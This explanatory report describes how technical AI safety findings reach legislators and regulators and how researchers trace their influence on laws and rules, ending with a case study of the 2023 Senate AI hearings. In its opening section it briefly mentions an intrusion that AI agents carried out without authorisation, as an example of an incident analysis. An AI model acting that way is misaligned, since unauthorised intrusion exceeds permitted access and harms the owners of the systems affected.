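# How Technical AI Safety Findings Reach Legislators and Regulators, and What They Change

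## How does a technical finding reach a law or an agency decision?

Researchers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) study what AI systems can do, how they fail and how well their safeguards hold. They work in AI companies, universities, non-profit laboratories and, since 2023, government institutes. Legislators and regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union need their results when deciding which systems to regulate and what to require of the companies that build them. Few of these officials can read the research unaided, so it reaches them through witnesses, aides, advisers, official reports and newspapers. Showing that the research changed what officials wrote or did is much harder than showing that they heard about it.

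Four kinds of results, or findings, from this technical work come up in policy debates. In a model evaluation, testers give an AI model a fixed set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and score how many it completes. In an experiment, researchers change one condition and compare outcomes. An uplift study, for instance, compares how well people do a harmful task with and without a model. A measurement records a quantity, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. An incident analysis reconstructs something that went wrong in practice, such as an intrusion that AI agents carried out without authorisation. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, though laws differ on which models count.

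The same technical finding can support different policies. If a model completes a simulated attack in a quarter of its attempts, a legislator could take that as grounds for a reporting duty, a ban on release, more money for network defence or no action. Someone has to turn the finding into a definition, threshold, duty or power, and procedure largely determines who does so and when.

### A bill in the US Congress

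Many federal bills do not follow the fixed route described in textbooks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), but the stages of that route still show where evidence can enter the process.

Drafting is the first stage at which technical findings can enter a law, and the one most open to them. Only members can introduce a bill, but they and their aides write it with help from nonpartisan attorneys in each chamber's Legislative Counsel office, and they may consult whomever they like. Technical details often enter at this stage, including the choice of numerical thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

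The bill then goes to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair decides which ones get attention, so even a well-supported proposal may stall. If the chair schedules a hearing, invited witnesses speak briefly, submit a longer written statement and answer members' questions. Members and staff also assess proposals in informal briefings, and a bill can advance without a hearing. A hearing transcript is therefore a poor guide to what a committee knew or which experts influenced the bill.

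At the markup, committee members propose and vote on changes to the bill's text, which can include replacing it entirely. Evidence can change the bill at this point only if a member has turned it into an amendment. The chair normally chooses the text under consideration, and committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to support the result. The committee often files a report with the bill that explains its provisions and any changes, so the report is a natural place to look for the research behind a clause.

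The House passes most of its bills under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, forbids floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. For most other bills, the Rules Committee, which the majority leadership controls, decides which amendments members may offer. A new finding can still sway votes on the House floor, but it is unlikely to change a bill's wording. Senators have more freedom, since they can usually debate at length and propose amendments on unrelated subjects. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes.

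Both chambers must agree on identical text. Often the second chamber accepts what the first one passed. Otherwise they trade amendments or appoint a conference committee, whose members negotiate a compromise, partly in informal talks, that neither chamber can then amend. A provision can be dropped at this stage even if good evidence supports it. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, writes that the administration usually lobbies for last changes while the two chambers' defence bills are being merged. In 2025, she reports, the chip maker Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, that stripped the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given US companies first access to advanced chips before any sale to China.

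The president can sign or veto bills that Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so Congress usually accommodates the president's position while it can still change the bill. His technical advisers can therefore influence the text before it reaches him.

### A decision by a US agency

An agency can act only within the authority that Congress has given it or, in some cases, that the president has delegated (Federal Register, *The Rulemaking Process*, 2013). Even an alarming test result does not expand that authority.

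An agency with the legal authority to make a binding rule ordinarily does so through "notice and comment", which the Congressional Research Service describes in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The agency publishes a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and typically allows at least 30 days for public comments. It reviews the comments, may revise the proposal, and publishes a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and replies to the comments. A court can strike down the rule if the agency acted arbitrarily. The agency has to answer technical comments on a proposed rule, whereas members of Congress owe witnesses no written reply to their testimony.

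Significant rules also go through a less visible review. The agency sends both the proposal and the final version to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House unit, before publishing them. That office checks the cost-benefit analysis, gathers other agencies' views and makes sure the rule fits the president's policy.

Many agency actions skip notice and comment. Guidance, contracts, grants and matters of military or foreign affairs are exempt, and an agency can go straight to a final rule if the usual process would be impracticable or against the public interest. Congress has also exempted export controls, including those on AI chips. Much of what agencies do about frontier models therefore leaves no public record of evidence and replies. Agencies sometimes invite comment anyway. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency,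 asked for views on a proposed policy statement about when federal law overrides state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC raised a legal objection that technical findings could not settle. It said the commission had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In the United Kingdom and the European Union, the openings for evidence come at other stages. The UK government writes most bills that become law, so evidence tends to matter early, inside ministries. A House of Commons committee can take evidence on a bill before going through it clause by clause. Separate select committees investigate and make recommendations, and the government normally replies, but they do not amend bills. In the European Union, the Commission proposes nearly all laws, usually with a published impact assessment for the major ones. The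 European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, amend the proposal separately and then settle their differences in closed talks called trilogues. Much technical detail comes later, in guidelines, standards and codes of practice, and outside experts can have more say over these than over the law itself.

### The channels

In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to fellow evaluators of public programmes, the Harvard scholar Carol Weiss named five ways research reaches policymakers: their staff, expert commissions, the mass media, interest groups, and "issue networks", the loose circles of officials, academics and advocates who follow one subject for years. AI policy uses all five, and it also has channels that few fields had then, such as government institutes that test commercial products for dangerous abilities.

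| Channel | Who speaks | Who listens | Is the exchange public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee hearings | Invited researchers, executives, officials and advocates | Committee members and their staff | Usually, with written testimony; some sessions are closed |
| Private briefings | Researchers, companies, advocacy groups, security officials | Legislators, aides, ministers, agency staff | No |
| Government testing institutes | Government scientists, such as those at CAISI (the US Commerce Department's AI-testing centre) and the UK AI Security Institute | Ministers, other agencies, the developers of the models | Partly; institutes publish some results and keep others confidential |
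| Expert committees | Academics and specialists whom a government appoints | The government or legislature that appointed them | The final report usually is; deliberations often are not |
| International scientific reports | Scientists from many countries | Many governments at once | The report is; exchanges over drafts mostly are not |
| Staff fellows | Technical specialists on temporary placement in a public office | The legislator or official they work for | No |
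| Think tanks | Policy researchers | Aides, officials, journalists | Publications are; meetings and suggested wording are not |
| Comments on proposed rules | Anyone | The agency writing the rule | Yes, for the most part |
| Press coverage and open letters | Researchers, journalists, company insiders | Everyone in the debate | Yes |

The people closest to a bill's wording, such as a fellow in a legislator's office or a lobbyist with a draft clause, mostly work in private. Public channels have a different advantage. Weiss observed that when a newspaper covers a study, policymakers know that their rivals have all seen the story and that someone will ask about it.

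She also found that legislators were more receptive to research from interest groups than from people claiming to be neutral. They understood what an interest group wanted, but when an academic came to them with data, they wondered, "What's in it for them?" Her finding is relevant to AI because the companies that lobby on a bill often also hold the most detailed test results on their own models.

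New channels for technical findings are still forming. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members of both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus intends to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to work out the cause and inform Congress's response.

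### What it means to use research

Officials can use the same finding in quite different ways, and the standard terms for these uses date from the 1970s. Alkin and King (2016), in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, trace "instrumental" and "conceptual" use to Robert Rich and "symbolic" use to Karin Knorr, though Weiss often gets credit for them. Her main contribution was to develop the idea of conceptual use, which she called enlightenment.

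Instrumental use means that research settles a choice. For example, an agency deciding between two conditions for releasing a model might pick the stricter one because of a test result. Conceptual use means that research changes how people see a problem, without leading directly to any single decision. Legislators who had thought of AI as a matter of consumer protection might begin to treat it as one of national security, and their later bills would reflect that. Symbolic use means that research serves to justify a decision already made. Knorr also counted it as symbolic use when an official announces a study to signal concern while putting off the action the problem calls for.

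Weiss thought the conceptual kind far more common than people assume. She wrote in 1977, in a passage Conaway quotes, that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, gives her reasons. For a study to settle a decision directly, the decision must be well defined, someone must have the authority to make it, and the question must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear and strong, fit the available options, arrive while decision-makers are still considering the issue, and not conflict with powerful political interests. She thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect all this as a rule, and held that when a study does directly affect a decision, the decision is usually narrow and low-level.

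Many decisions also have no clear moment of choice. People in many offices take small steps that gradually rule out options until a policy exists, and they act on what they already know. Research can influence them only if it is already common knowledge among them.

The categories can overlap. Donald Pelz, whose examples Alkin and King repeat, imagined an official choosing between options A and B. If evidence persuades her to choose A, the use is instrumental. If she has already chosen B and the evidence strengthens her belief in it, the use is conceptual. If she shows the same evidence to a legislative committee to defend B, the use is symbolic. An outsider reading the committee's record would see only the symbolic use. A citation in a law's preamble or a minister's speech is therefore weak evidence that the research changed anything, and conceptual use, which may matter more, often leaves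 no citation.

### How findings go astray

A finding can also fail to arrive intact in four ways. People *weaken* it when they state it less strongly than the evidence supports, as when "testers observed this behaviour" becomes "some experts have concerns". Toning down a claim that went beyond its data is a correction, not weakening.

To *distort* a finding is to change its content, for example by turning a result for one model under test conditions into a statement about AI in general, or a worst case into a forecast. Weiss noted that interest groups pass on whatever supports their case, and that legislators expect this and rely on the other side to point out the errors. This works adequately when the other side is informed. The slow spread of ideas that she called enlightenment has no such check, and she accepted that it can spread wrong generalisations as well as sound ones.

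Companies and governments withhold findings, sometimes for good reason, since a detailed account of how a model helped with an attack could help other attackers. They also do it to protect commercial interests or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders may never learn that a withheld result existed, so any count of such cases is likely too low. The FRONTIER Act would address part of the problem by requiring developers to report AI incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

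Finally, officials may *ignore* a finding that reached them intact, which is an old complaint. Alkin and King mention a nineteenth-century survey of Boston schoolchildren that ended after two years because nobody used the results, and the many evaluations of 1960s social programmes that went unused. The 1960s researchers were partly to blame, because they often misunderstood the programmes they were studying. A legislator who considers a test result but decides that regulation would cost too much has disagreed with the case for regulating, not ignored the finding.

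As of early December 2026, Congress has no general law on the safety of frontier models. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes several bills and drafts in circulation but no consensus on their core ideas or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Narrower measures have moved further. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that a permitting law President Trump signed on 3 December requires new data centres to plan for the cost or supply of their electricity. Congressional leaders have also cleared three curbs on chip sales to China for a defence bill that has not yet passed. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but with 56 Senate seats they will need Republican votes to end debate on most bills, and Trump can still veto legislation.

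## How can anyone tell that research changed the text of a law?

Legislators seldom explain where a sentence in a law came from, so people who study influence have to infer it. They count citations, compare texts, measure how much each group got of what it asked for, reconstruct the decision from documents and interviews, request government records, and read what officials say about their sources. Any of these methods can credit the wrong source, and some miss influence altogether. For example, if a state legislature makes AI developers report serious safety incidents a year after a research institute recommended such a duty, the institute may claim credit for the clause, but the drafters could have copied it from another state's bill, adapted it from the rules for airlines, or settled on it before the institute published anything.

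### Counting citations

Counting how often official documents cite research takes little work once someone has collected the documents and matched their references to publications. Two databases now make this possible on a large scale. Overton tracks policy documents and the works they cite, and Dimensions holds details of 122 million scientific publications. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) linked the two in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* to find out who cites science in US politics. They analyzed 49,345 documents from congressional committees (reports since 1995 and hearing records since 2001) and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning.

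Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite science than those from committees under Republican control. Among think tanks, documents from the left were more than five times as likely to do so as documents from the right. Other differences between committees could have produced the gap, so the study also followed committees that changed hands. After a switch from Republican to Democratic control, a committee's documents contained on average 196 more citations to science over the next term of Congress. The same test on earlier terms, when no switch had happened, showed no such jump.

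The two sides also cite different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the cited science was common to both, compared with 12 to 13% when the citations were reshuffled at random, keeping the totals for each paper and each party. Many papers were cited only once and could not have been shared. Among papers cited at least twice, both parties' committees had cited 31.1%, against an expected 58.7%. Different agendas explain only part of this, because the gap remained in comparisons of documents with nearly identical titles. Two think-tank papers on the minimum wage, one from the left-of-centre Urban Institute and one from the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute, cited 62 studies between them and had one in common.

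Trust in scientists may be part of the reason. In a survey of roughly 3,500 congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and other political professionals, 96.0% of Democrats and 63.7% of Republicans trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge.

*Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) examines the few papers that both sides cite. These made up 6.70% of the total, against 14.08% expected by chance. They were more prominent than papers cited by only one side, with nearly 70% ranking among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 55%. The difference remained among papers on almost the same subject. Shared citations clustered in economics, public finance and healthcare costs. In computer science, the field that produces most findings on AI risk, they reached only 20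 to 25% of the expected rate. Furnas and Wang describe their results as correlational, so a paper's prominence may not be why both sides cited it.

None of this shows that a paper changed a law. The committee documents include witnesses' prepared statements, so a citation may come from a witness without anyone on the committee having read the paper. Committee reports and hearing records are also separate from the statute, and they can cite many studies without its text changing. A citation may also be purely symbolic, in Knorr's sense. Furnas and colleagues leave the question of which citations are "substantive" and which are "strategic" to future work. In the Northwestern University news release *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare*, Furnas says he would like to look next at how policymakers use the science, beyond what they cite.

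A citation count built on scientific publications will also miss many findings on frontier models, which tend to appear as preprints (papers posted before peer review), company reports or posts on an institute's website, often within weeks of a model's release. The data stop in 2021, before ChatGPT. The papers that only one party's committees cited were about eight years old on average, and fewer than 2% were preprints. At that pace, a committee sitting in 2026 would be citing work from about 2018.

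### Comparing wording

Drafters often copy language without citing it, and text reuse, meaning wording that two documents share, can reveal this. The basic technique is to compare short sequences of consecutive words. For example, a research report might recommend that "developers should report critical safety incidents to the state", and a bill might say that "developers shall report critical safety incidents to the office". Each quotation has nine words and therefore seven three-word sequences. Both contain "report critical safety", "critical safety incidents", "safety incidents to" and "incidents to the". Together they have 7 + 7 − 4 = 10 distinct sequences, of which they share four, for a score of 0.4.

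"Companies must tell the agency about serious accidents" means much the same as the other two sentences, but it shares no three-word sequence with either and so scores zero against both. An idea that a legislative attorney takes from a report and rewrites in the house style will also score zero in this way. The score of 0.4 is misleading too, because it treats "should" and "shall" as any other pair of words, although changing "should" to "shall" turns advice into a legal duty. Stock phrases cause the opposite error, since thousands of unrelated bills contain "as soon as practicable after the date of enactment of this Act".

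Scholars of Congress have mostly used an alignment algorithm that finds the best-matching stretch of words in two texts. It tolerates small insertions and deletions but fails on paraphrase. In *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) trained language models to compare bills more accurately. They split the 10,621 bills of the 2009–2010 Congress into subsections, removed the boilerplate, and had nine people label 4,721 pairs on a five-step scale from "unrelated" to "identical". Because labelling is expensive, they also made artificial pairs by cutting, inserting and swapping words in real subsections. On a score that weights the five classes equally, the best models trained on the human labels alone reached about 77 out of 100, compared with about 38 for the alignment algorithm. The best model trained with the artificial pairs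 as well put 88.9% of the pairs in the right class.

The model did worst on pairs labelled "partially related", which share less than half their text, and it struggled with longer passages. On 1,091 pairs of whole sections from bills connected to the 2010 health-care law, it chose the right category out of four 52.4% of the time, compared with 42.8% for alignment. A clause that takes one idea from a research report would probably be only partially related to that report. Both passages in each training pair also came from bills, and a scientific report is written very differently from a bill, so the 88.9% does not carry over to comparing reports with laws.

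Federal rulemaking offers better evidence, because agencies publish the proposal, the comments and the final rule. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on such records, sampled 1,000 cases that paired a public comment with a provision the agency had changed or added. A language model sorted them. It labeled 13.8% "direct uptake", meaning that the final rule contained specific phrasing from the comment that the proposal had lacked. In another 15.8% the agency addressed the concern in its own words, in 35.0% the comment and the provision merely shared a topic, and in 35.4% the agency rejected the suggestion. A human check confirmed 80% of the "direct uptake" labels, which would lower that share to about 11%, before counting any borrowing the model missed. The sample includes only provisions that changed, so the share of all comments that affect a rule's text must be smaller.

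*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports that policymakers and analysts already use commercial language models to score AI bills, and that the results vary with the prompt and the model. Even a score that comes out the same every time can be wrong, as the title of *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) warns. That paper uses 857 submissions to the European Commission's AI consultations of 2020 and 2021. For 348 of these, the organisation had also answered survey questions about its concerns, so a reading of the text can be checked against its answers. Most collections of policy documents have no comparable second source.

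### Measuring who got what they asked for

Preference attainment measures how close the final law comes to what each group wanted, regardless of its wording. It requires a clear statement of each group's position and a scale that can hold both the positions and the outcome. Suppose an industry association wants 30 days to report an incident, a research group wants a limit of 3 days, and the law sets 12. The two demands are 27 days apart. The law is 18 days from the association's position, so the association scores 1 − 18/27, or 0.33. It is 9 days from the researchers' position, so they score 0.67.

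The researchers appear to have done twice as well, but the legislature may have picked 12 days before hearing from either side. A group gets a perfect score if it asks for what was going to happen anyway, and a poor one if it opens with an extreme demand as a bargaining tactic, even if it is satisfied with the result. The method also misses proposals that lobbyists kept out of the bill from the start, since there is no clause to measure.

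Two student theses have applied related methods to the EU's AI Act, using the European Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper, the policy document that preceded the bill. For his Leiden master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) began with 440 position papers and kept the 326 that met his requirements on language and content. He wrote rules that assign a sentence to a theme, such as innovation, fundamental rights or regulatory design, when it contains certain word patterns. The rules matched about 9% of the sentences in an average paper. He then grouped the papers into six clusters with similar priorities and compared each cluster's mix of themes with those of the White Paper and the final 2024 Act.

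Clusters concerned with regulatory design and oversight were closest to the Act. Those that stressed innovation, and one made up mostly of companies and business associations, were furthest from it, with the rights-oriented cluster in between. Lake argues that the form of EU law explains the pattern. A regulation has to assign duties and set up enforcement, so demands that already look like duties survive, whoever made them. This is plausible, and if so, resemblance to the final text is weak evidence of who persuaded whom. Lake states that he measured correspondence and that showing cause would take process tracing.

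His results depend on coding choices that another student might have made differently. He gives the example of a sentence arguing that documentation rules hamper innovation without improving accountability. He files it under proportionality, but it could also go under innovation or accountability. He also compares only the White Paper and the final Act, skipping the Commission's 2021 proposal, so his comparison can't separate changes officials made while drafting from changes that came out of the later negotiations and the lobbying around them. The consultation took place in 2020, so no submission could have contained a finding on the models that came after ChatGPT.

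The other thesis is Loehr's *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (2022), written for a master's degree at Lund. Loehr used computer-assisted text analysis on the same consultation and found that civil-society groups, though fewer, had more success than he expected. He finished two years before the EU adopted the Act, so he could not have measured success in the final law. He prefers text analysis to interviews because lobbyists and officials may give slanted accounts, and he holds that algorithms avoid bias. Lake's documentation example suggests that bias can still enter through the rules the analyst writes.

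Researchers can also match the views of individual legislators with those of lobby groups. *Discovering Lobby-Parliamentarian Alignments through NLP* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2024) compared nearly 49,000 position papers from 2,558 lobby groups with the speeches and amendments of members of the European Parliament between 2014 and 2019. Amendments are written very differently from position papers, so the researchers gave a language model the old and new wording of each article and had it write a sentence that a lobby supporting the change might publish. Software then converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and scored every pair of a member and a lobby by their closest match. For speeches, the researchers could also discard matches in which the texts contradicted each other, such as a speech for raising a tax and a paper for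 cutting it.

No list of true alliances exists to check the results against, so the study used two stand-ins, records of who had retweeted whom and of declared meetings. At the chosen cut-off, the method found 32.5% of the pairs with a retweet link and wrongly flagged 5% of the pairs without one. Both stand-ins are rough, since members also meet lobbyists they disagree with, and many do not disclose their meetings. The study describes its matches as evidence of a "potential convergence of views" and reports only group-level patterns, to avoid harming the reputation of individual members. The 2023 preprint was titled *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, but the method can detect only what the published version calls "alignments".

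### Reconstructing the decision

Process tracing follows a single decision step by step. An investigator lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence each would leave, and looks for it in dated drafts, meeting notes, emails and interviews. The institute's report can explain the incident-reporting clause only if the drafter had seen the report before the clause first appeared in a draft. Showing that she had would not rule out the other explanations, because drafters see many reports.

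Evidence is stronger when it would be surprising if the explanation were false. Suppose the investigator starts by thinking there is a 25% chance that the report prompted the clause, which is odds of 1:3. He then finds the report in the drafter's file from the week the clause appeared, with the relevant passage marked. He would expect to find this in 60% of cases where the report prompted the clause and 5% of cases where it did not. The find is therefore 12 times likelier if the report prompted the clause, which raises the odds to 12:3, a probability of 80%. Learning that the drafter and the institute's director had attended the same conference would barely change the odds, since people in one policy field attend the same conferences anyway. Nobody knows these percentages exactly, but writing them down forces an investigator to ask how often the clue would turn up by coincidence.

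The method is slow and covers one case at a time. It also relies on the memories of people who have reasons to misremember. An aide would rather credit a distinguished professor than a lobbyist, and a research group that depends on grants benefits from claiming influence. Dated documents are more reliable than recollections, though people choose what to put in writing.

Some of those documents become public through freedom-of-information requests, which let members of the public demand official records. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, so the public can see a senator's correspondence with an AI laboratory only if someone leaks or donates it. Agencies can also withhold internal deliberations and trade secrets, which include much of what an investigator would want to know about frontier models. Requests also can't recover discussions that officials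 didn't write down or records they didn't keep.

Such requests still produce complete collections of documents that would otherwise stay closed. *Shifting battlegrounds*, a study of lobbying over the EU's data-protection law, obtained all the documents that lobbyists had submitted in two consultations and used software to sort them by topic. In the earlier phase, firms tried to influence what the law would cover. In the later one, they responded more to the particular interests of other groups. The submissions are good evidence of what firms argued and when, but they don't show whether any official accepted the arguments.

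### What officials say about their sources

Sometimes officials state that they relied on a source. US agencies do this in the statement that accompanies a final rule. Legislatures do it in the findings at the start of a bill, in committee reports and in the analyses that staff write for members before a vote. A bill's author may also do it in a press release or a speech. Looking for these statements requires less inference than any other method, and it gives the clearest documented case in AI policy, California's 2025 frontier-model law, SB 53.

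A statement of reliance still needs checking against the text. Officials like to name prestigious sources, and an author may credit an expert report to reassure colleagues about a bill she had already drafted. Statements can also omit real influences. A legislator may prefer not to mention that a clause came from a company or from a group her party dislikes, and an aide who changed her mind after a good briefing may never record why. Weiss's conceptual use will almost never appear in these statements, because people may not remember where the idea came from.

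### Shared sources and the missing alternative

Two difficulties affect every method. First, a report and a law can agree because both drew on an older source. Duties to report accidents existed in aviation and medicine long before anyone proposed them for AI, and a research institute and a drafter could each have taken the idea from there. Second, the bill can influence the experts, when they read a draft and recommend what it already contains.

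Unusual details help to separate these cases. Teachers who suspect copying look for shared mistakes, because pupils can reach the same correct answers independently. Similarly, a bill that repeats a report's odd definition or misprint probably took it from that report or from another text that contains it, whereas a shared demand for "transparency" is almost no evidence of borrowing.

It is harder to show that a law would have been different without a finding, because nobody can observe what would have been written instead. Even if a drafter copied a sentence word for word from a report, she might have written an equivalent one without it.

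Researchers use partial substitutes. An earlier draft shows what the text looked like before the evidence arrived, which is why *DOCKET* starts from the proposed rule. But an election or a court ruling between drafts could also have changed the text. Comparing places gives weaker evidence. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the reports that AI committees in 18 US states have published, cites a finding by Parinandi and colleagues that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws. The committees may have helped, but a state whose politicians already want to regulate AI is also more likely to set up a committee, and the comparison alone cannot separate the two explanations. The committees that changed party control in the study by Furnas and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because the same committee can be compared before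 and after. That test shows that party control changes how often a committee cites science, but it leaves open whether the citations change what the committee writes into law.

### Three grades of proof

No single method can establish that research changed the text of a law, so claims of influence need to be graded by the evidence behind them. Three grades are enough for AI policy, where the records are mostly sparse.

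| Grade | What the evidence must include | The incident-reporting clause |
|---|---|---|
| Documented influence | The law, its official analysis or its author states that the text draws on the source, and the text agrees with the source | The committee's analysis credits the institute's report, and the clause contains the duty that the report recommended |
| Probable influence | Text, timing and access point to the source, but no official statement confirms it | The clause repeats the report's unusual definition of an incident, it entered the bill after publication, and the author's aides had met the institute's staff |
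| Unshown influence | Someone presented a finding and a decision followed, with nothing more to connect the two | The institute's director testified, and the legislature passed the clause five months later |

The same test applies to agency rules, orders and guidance. If officials say they relied on research but the text does not bear this out, influence has not been shown. A researcher's claim to have shaped a bill also counts as unshown unless the wording, the timing and a known contact with the drafters support it. The evidence does not establish even probable influence if another source fits it equally well.

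The grades rank the strength of evidence and don't measure the size of an effect. Documented influence may concern one definition in a long bill, and even then, an official can sincerely credit a report for a clause that would have passed without it. A grade of unshown influence doesn't mean the research had no influence. A private briefing that persuaded a committee chair to take up AI legislation would normally get the lowest grade, because it left no record and the chair had no reason to mention it.

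## Has expert testimony changed bills?

The influence of committee hearings is easier to trace than that of most other channels, because transcripts record what each witness proposed and when, and anyone can compare those proposals with later legislative text. For AI in the US Congress since 2023, this comparison identifies two documents whose authors credited witnesses. One is a short Senate bill on legal liability and the other is a blueprint for a broader law, and Congress enacted neither.

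### Who gets to testify

Ban, Park and You collected the names and employers of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed?*. Committees hold hearings to gather views on legislation, oversee agencies, investigate events and, in the Senate, consider the president's nominees. Staff and majority members suggest witnesses, and the chair makes the final decision. Since 1970 the minority has been entitled to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. Some panels represent a range of views, while others represent only one.

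In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You found that federal officials made up a quarter of the witnesses. Think tanks and universities together supplied 8.5%, corporations 8.9% and trade associations 6.5%. They also measured how much "analytical information" each testimony contained, meaning claims about the policy under discussion that could be proved false. Officials and researchers scored highest. Private citizens and religious groups scored lowest because they mostly spoke from experience. Witnesses gave more analysis when more members attended and spoke, and less when the committee was more polarised. The score doesn't measure whether the claims were correct.

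The timing of testimony matters as much as the mix of witnesses. Committees invite officials, think tanks and universities at higher rates when they have no bill in front of them. Once there is a specific bill, they turn more to trade associations, unions and membership groups, whose support can help pass it. Researchers therefore tend to testify before there is a bill to compare with their advice, which makes their influence hard to trace, though not necessarily small.

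Party politics also affects which witnesses committees call. Under divided government, they call fewer federal officials than when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and turn instead to think tanks, universities and Congress's own staff.

In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on new technology. The committees that had relied most on information from inside Congress then sharply cut the number of scientific and technical witnesses they invited, instead of calling more to make up for the loss. Ban and colleagues argue that Congress now has fewer resources for finding and preparing expert witnesses.

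The paper cites earlier case studies in which information from hearings changed the content of bills. Its own data cover who spoke at hearings, but not what happened to the legislation.

### The Senate hearings of 2023

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology held three hearings on AI regulation in 2023, on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September. Of the nine witnesses, five came from companies, four from universities and none from the federal government. The company and university shares are both far above the long-run averages.

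The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and the senior minority member, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted the series of hearings to lead to a law. Blumenthal opened each hearing with a list of the rules he favoured. The lists show which ideas he had before the witnesses spoke and which he picked up during the series.

At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for AI models above a capability threshold, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript. Senator Lindsey Graham, who compared AI with nuclear power plants, then asked him whether such tools should need a licence and whether a new agency should oversee them. Altman agreed to both. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to apply rules to particular uses of AI,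 with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses.

The official records of the July hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024) and the September hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025) show how Blumenthal's list changed. He and Hawley published their framework days before the September hearing.

| Proposal | Blumenthal's opening, 16 May | Blumenthal's opening, 25 July | Framework, September | Witness who had already proposed it |
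|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for independent researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes | None; he raised it first |
| Liability of AI companies for harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | None; he raised it first |
| Licences from a new oversight body | No | Yes | Yes | Altman, 16 May |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI | No | Yes | Yes | Montgomery, 16 May |
| Limits on exports to rival countries | No | No | Yes | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 25 July, in general terms |

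Licensing is the strongest case. Blumenthal did not mention it in his opening remarks in May, but Altman proposed it minutes later in his opening statement, and by July Blumenthal said he had "come to the conclusion" that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency. At the end of the September hearing, he told the witnesses that he could go down the framework and tie its proposals to specific comments by Altman and others. Two days later, he wrote in an email to supporters, *A new framework for regulating AI* (Blumenthal, 2023), that he had created the framework in consultation with industry leaders and experts. Because Blumenthal credited the witnesses and the framework's text agrees with their testimony, this is documented influence on the framework.

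It is a weak example of the grade, though. Blumenthal never said which comment had led to which proposal, and he had other possible sources. The law firm Pillsbury named Graham and three other senators who backed a federal AI agency at the May hearing, so Blumenthal could have taken the idea from colleagues. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, linked the framework to its own director's June testimony to a House committee, which had raised the possibility of a new agency "to license AI software". Senators also have reasons to be generous with credit when they thank witnesses or write to supporters.

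The other two additions also have other possible explanations. Days before the July hearing, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to watermark AI-generated content, and Blumenthal praised them in his opening statement. The Biden administration had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, so Blumenthal did not need Amodei's testimony to know about export limits.

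The short bill is the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230 is the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. In July, Blumenthal said that panelists at earlier hearings had told the subcommittee that Section 230 should not cover AI, and that he and Hawley had introduced the bill "based on that feedback". This also counts as documented influence under the definitions used here.

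Judging by the May transcript, the witnesses seem to have received too much credit for the bill. Blumenthal had criticised Section 230 in his opening statement, before anyone had testified. Graham then raised it with the witnesses, putting it to Altman as a leading question. Altman said that his company was not claiming the protection and that the country needed "a totally new approach". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, drew the distinction that best supports the bill, between reproducing content and generating it. Montgomery said that IBM had long favoured making the protection depend on reasonable care, which is different from removing it. The witnesses probably made the bill easier to introduce and defend, but its sponsors did not need them to come up with the idea.

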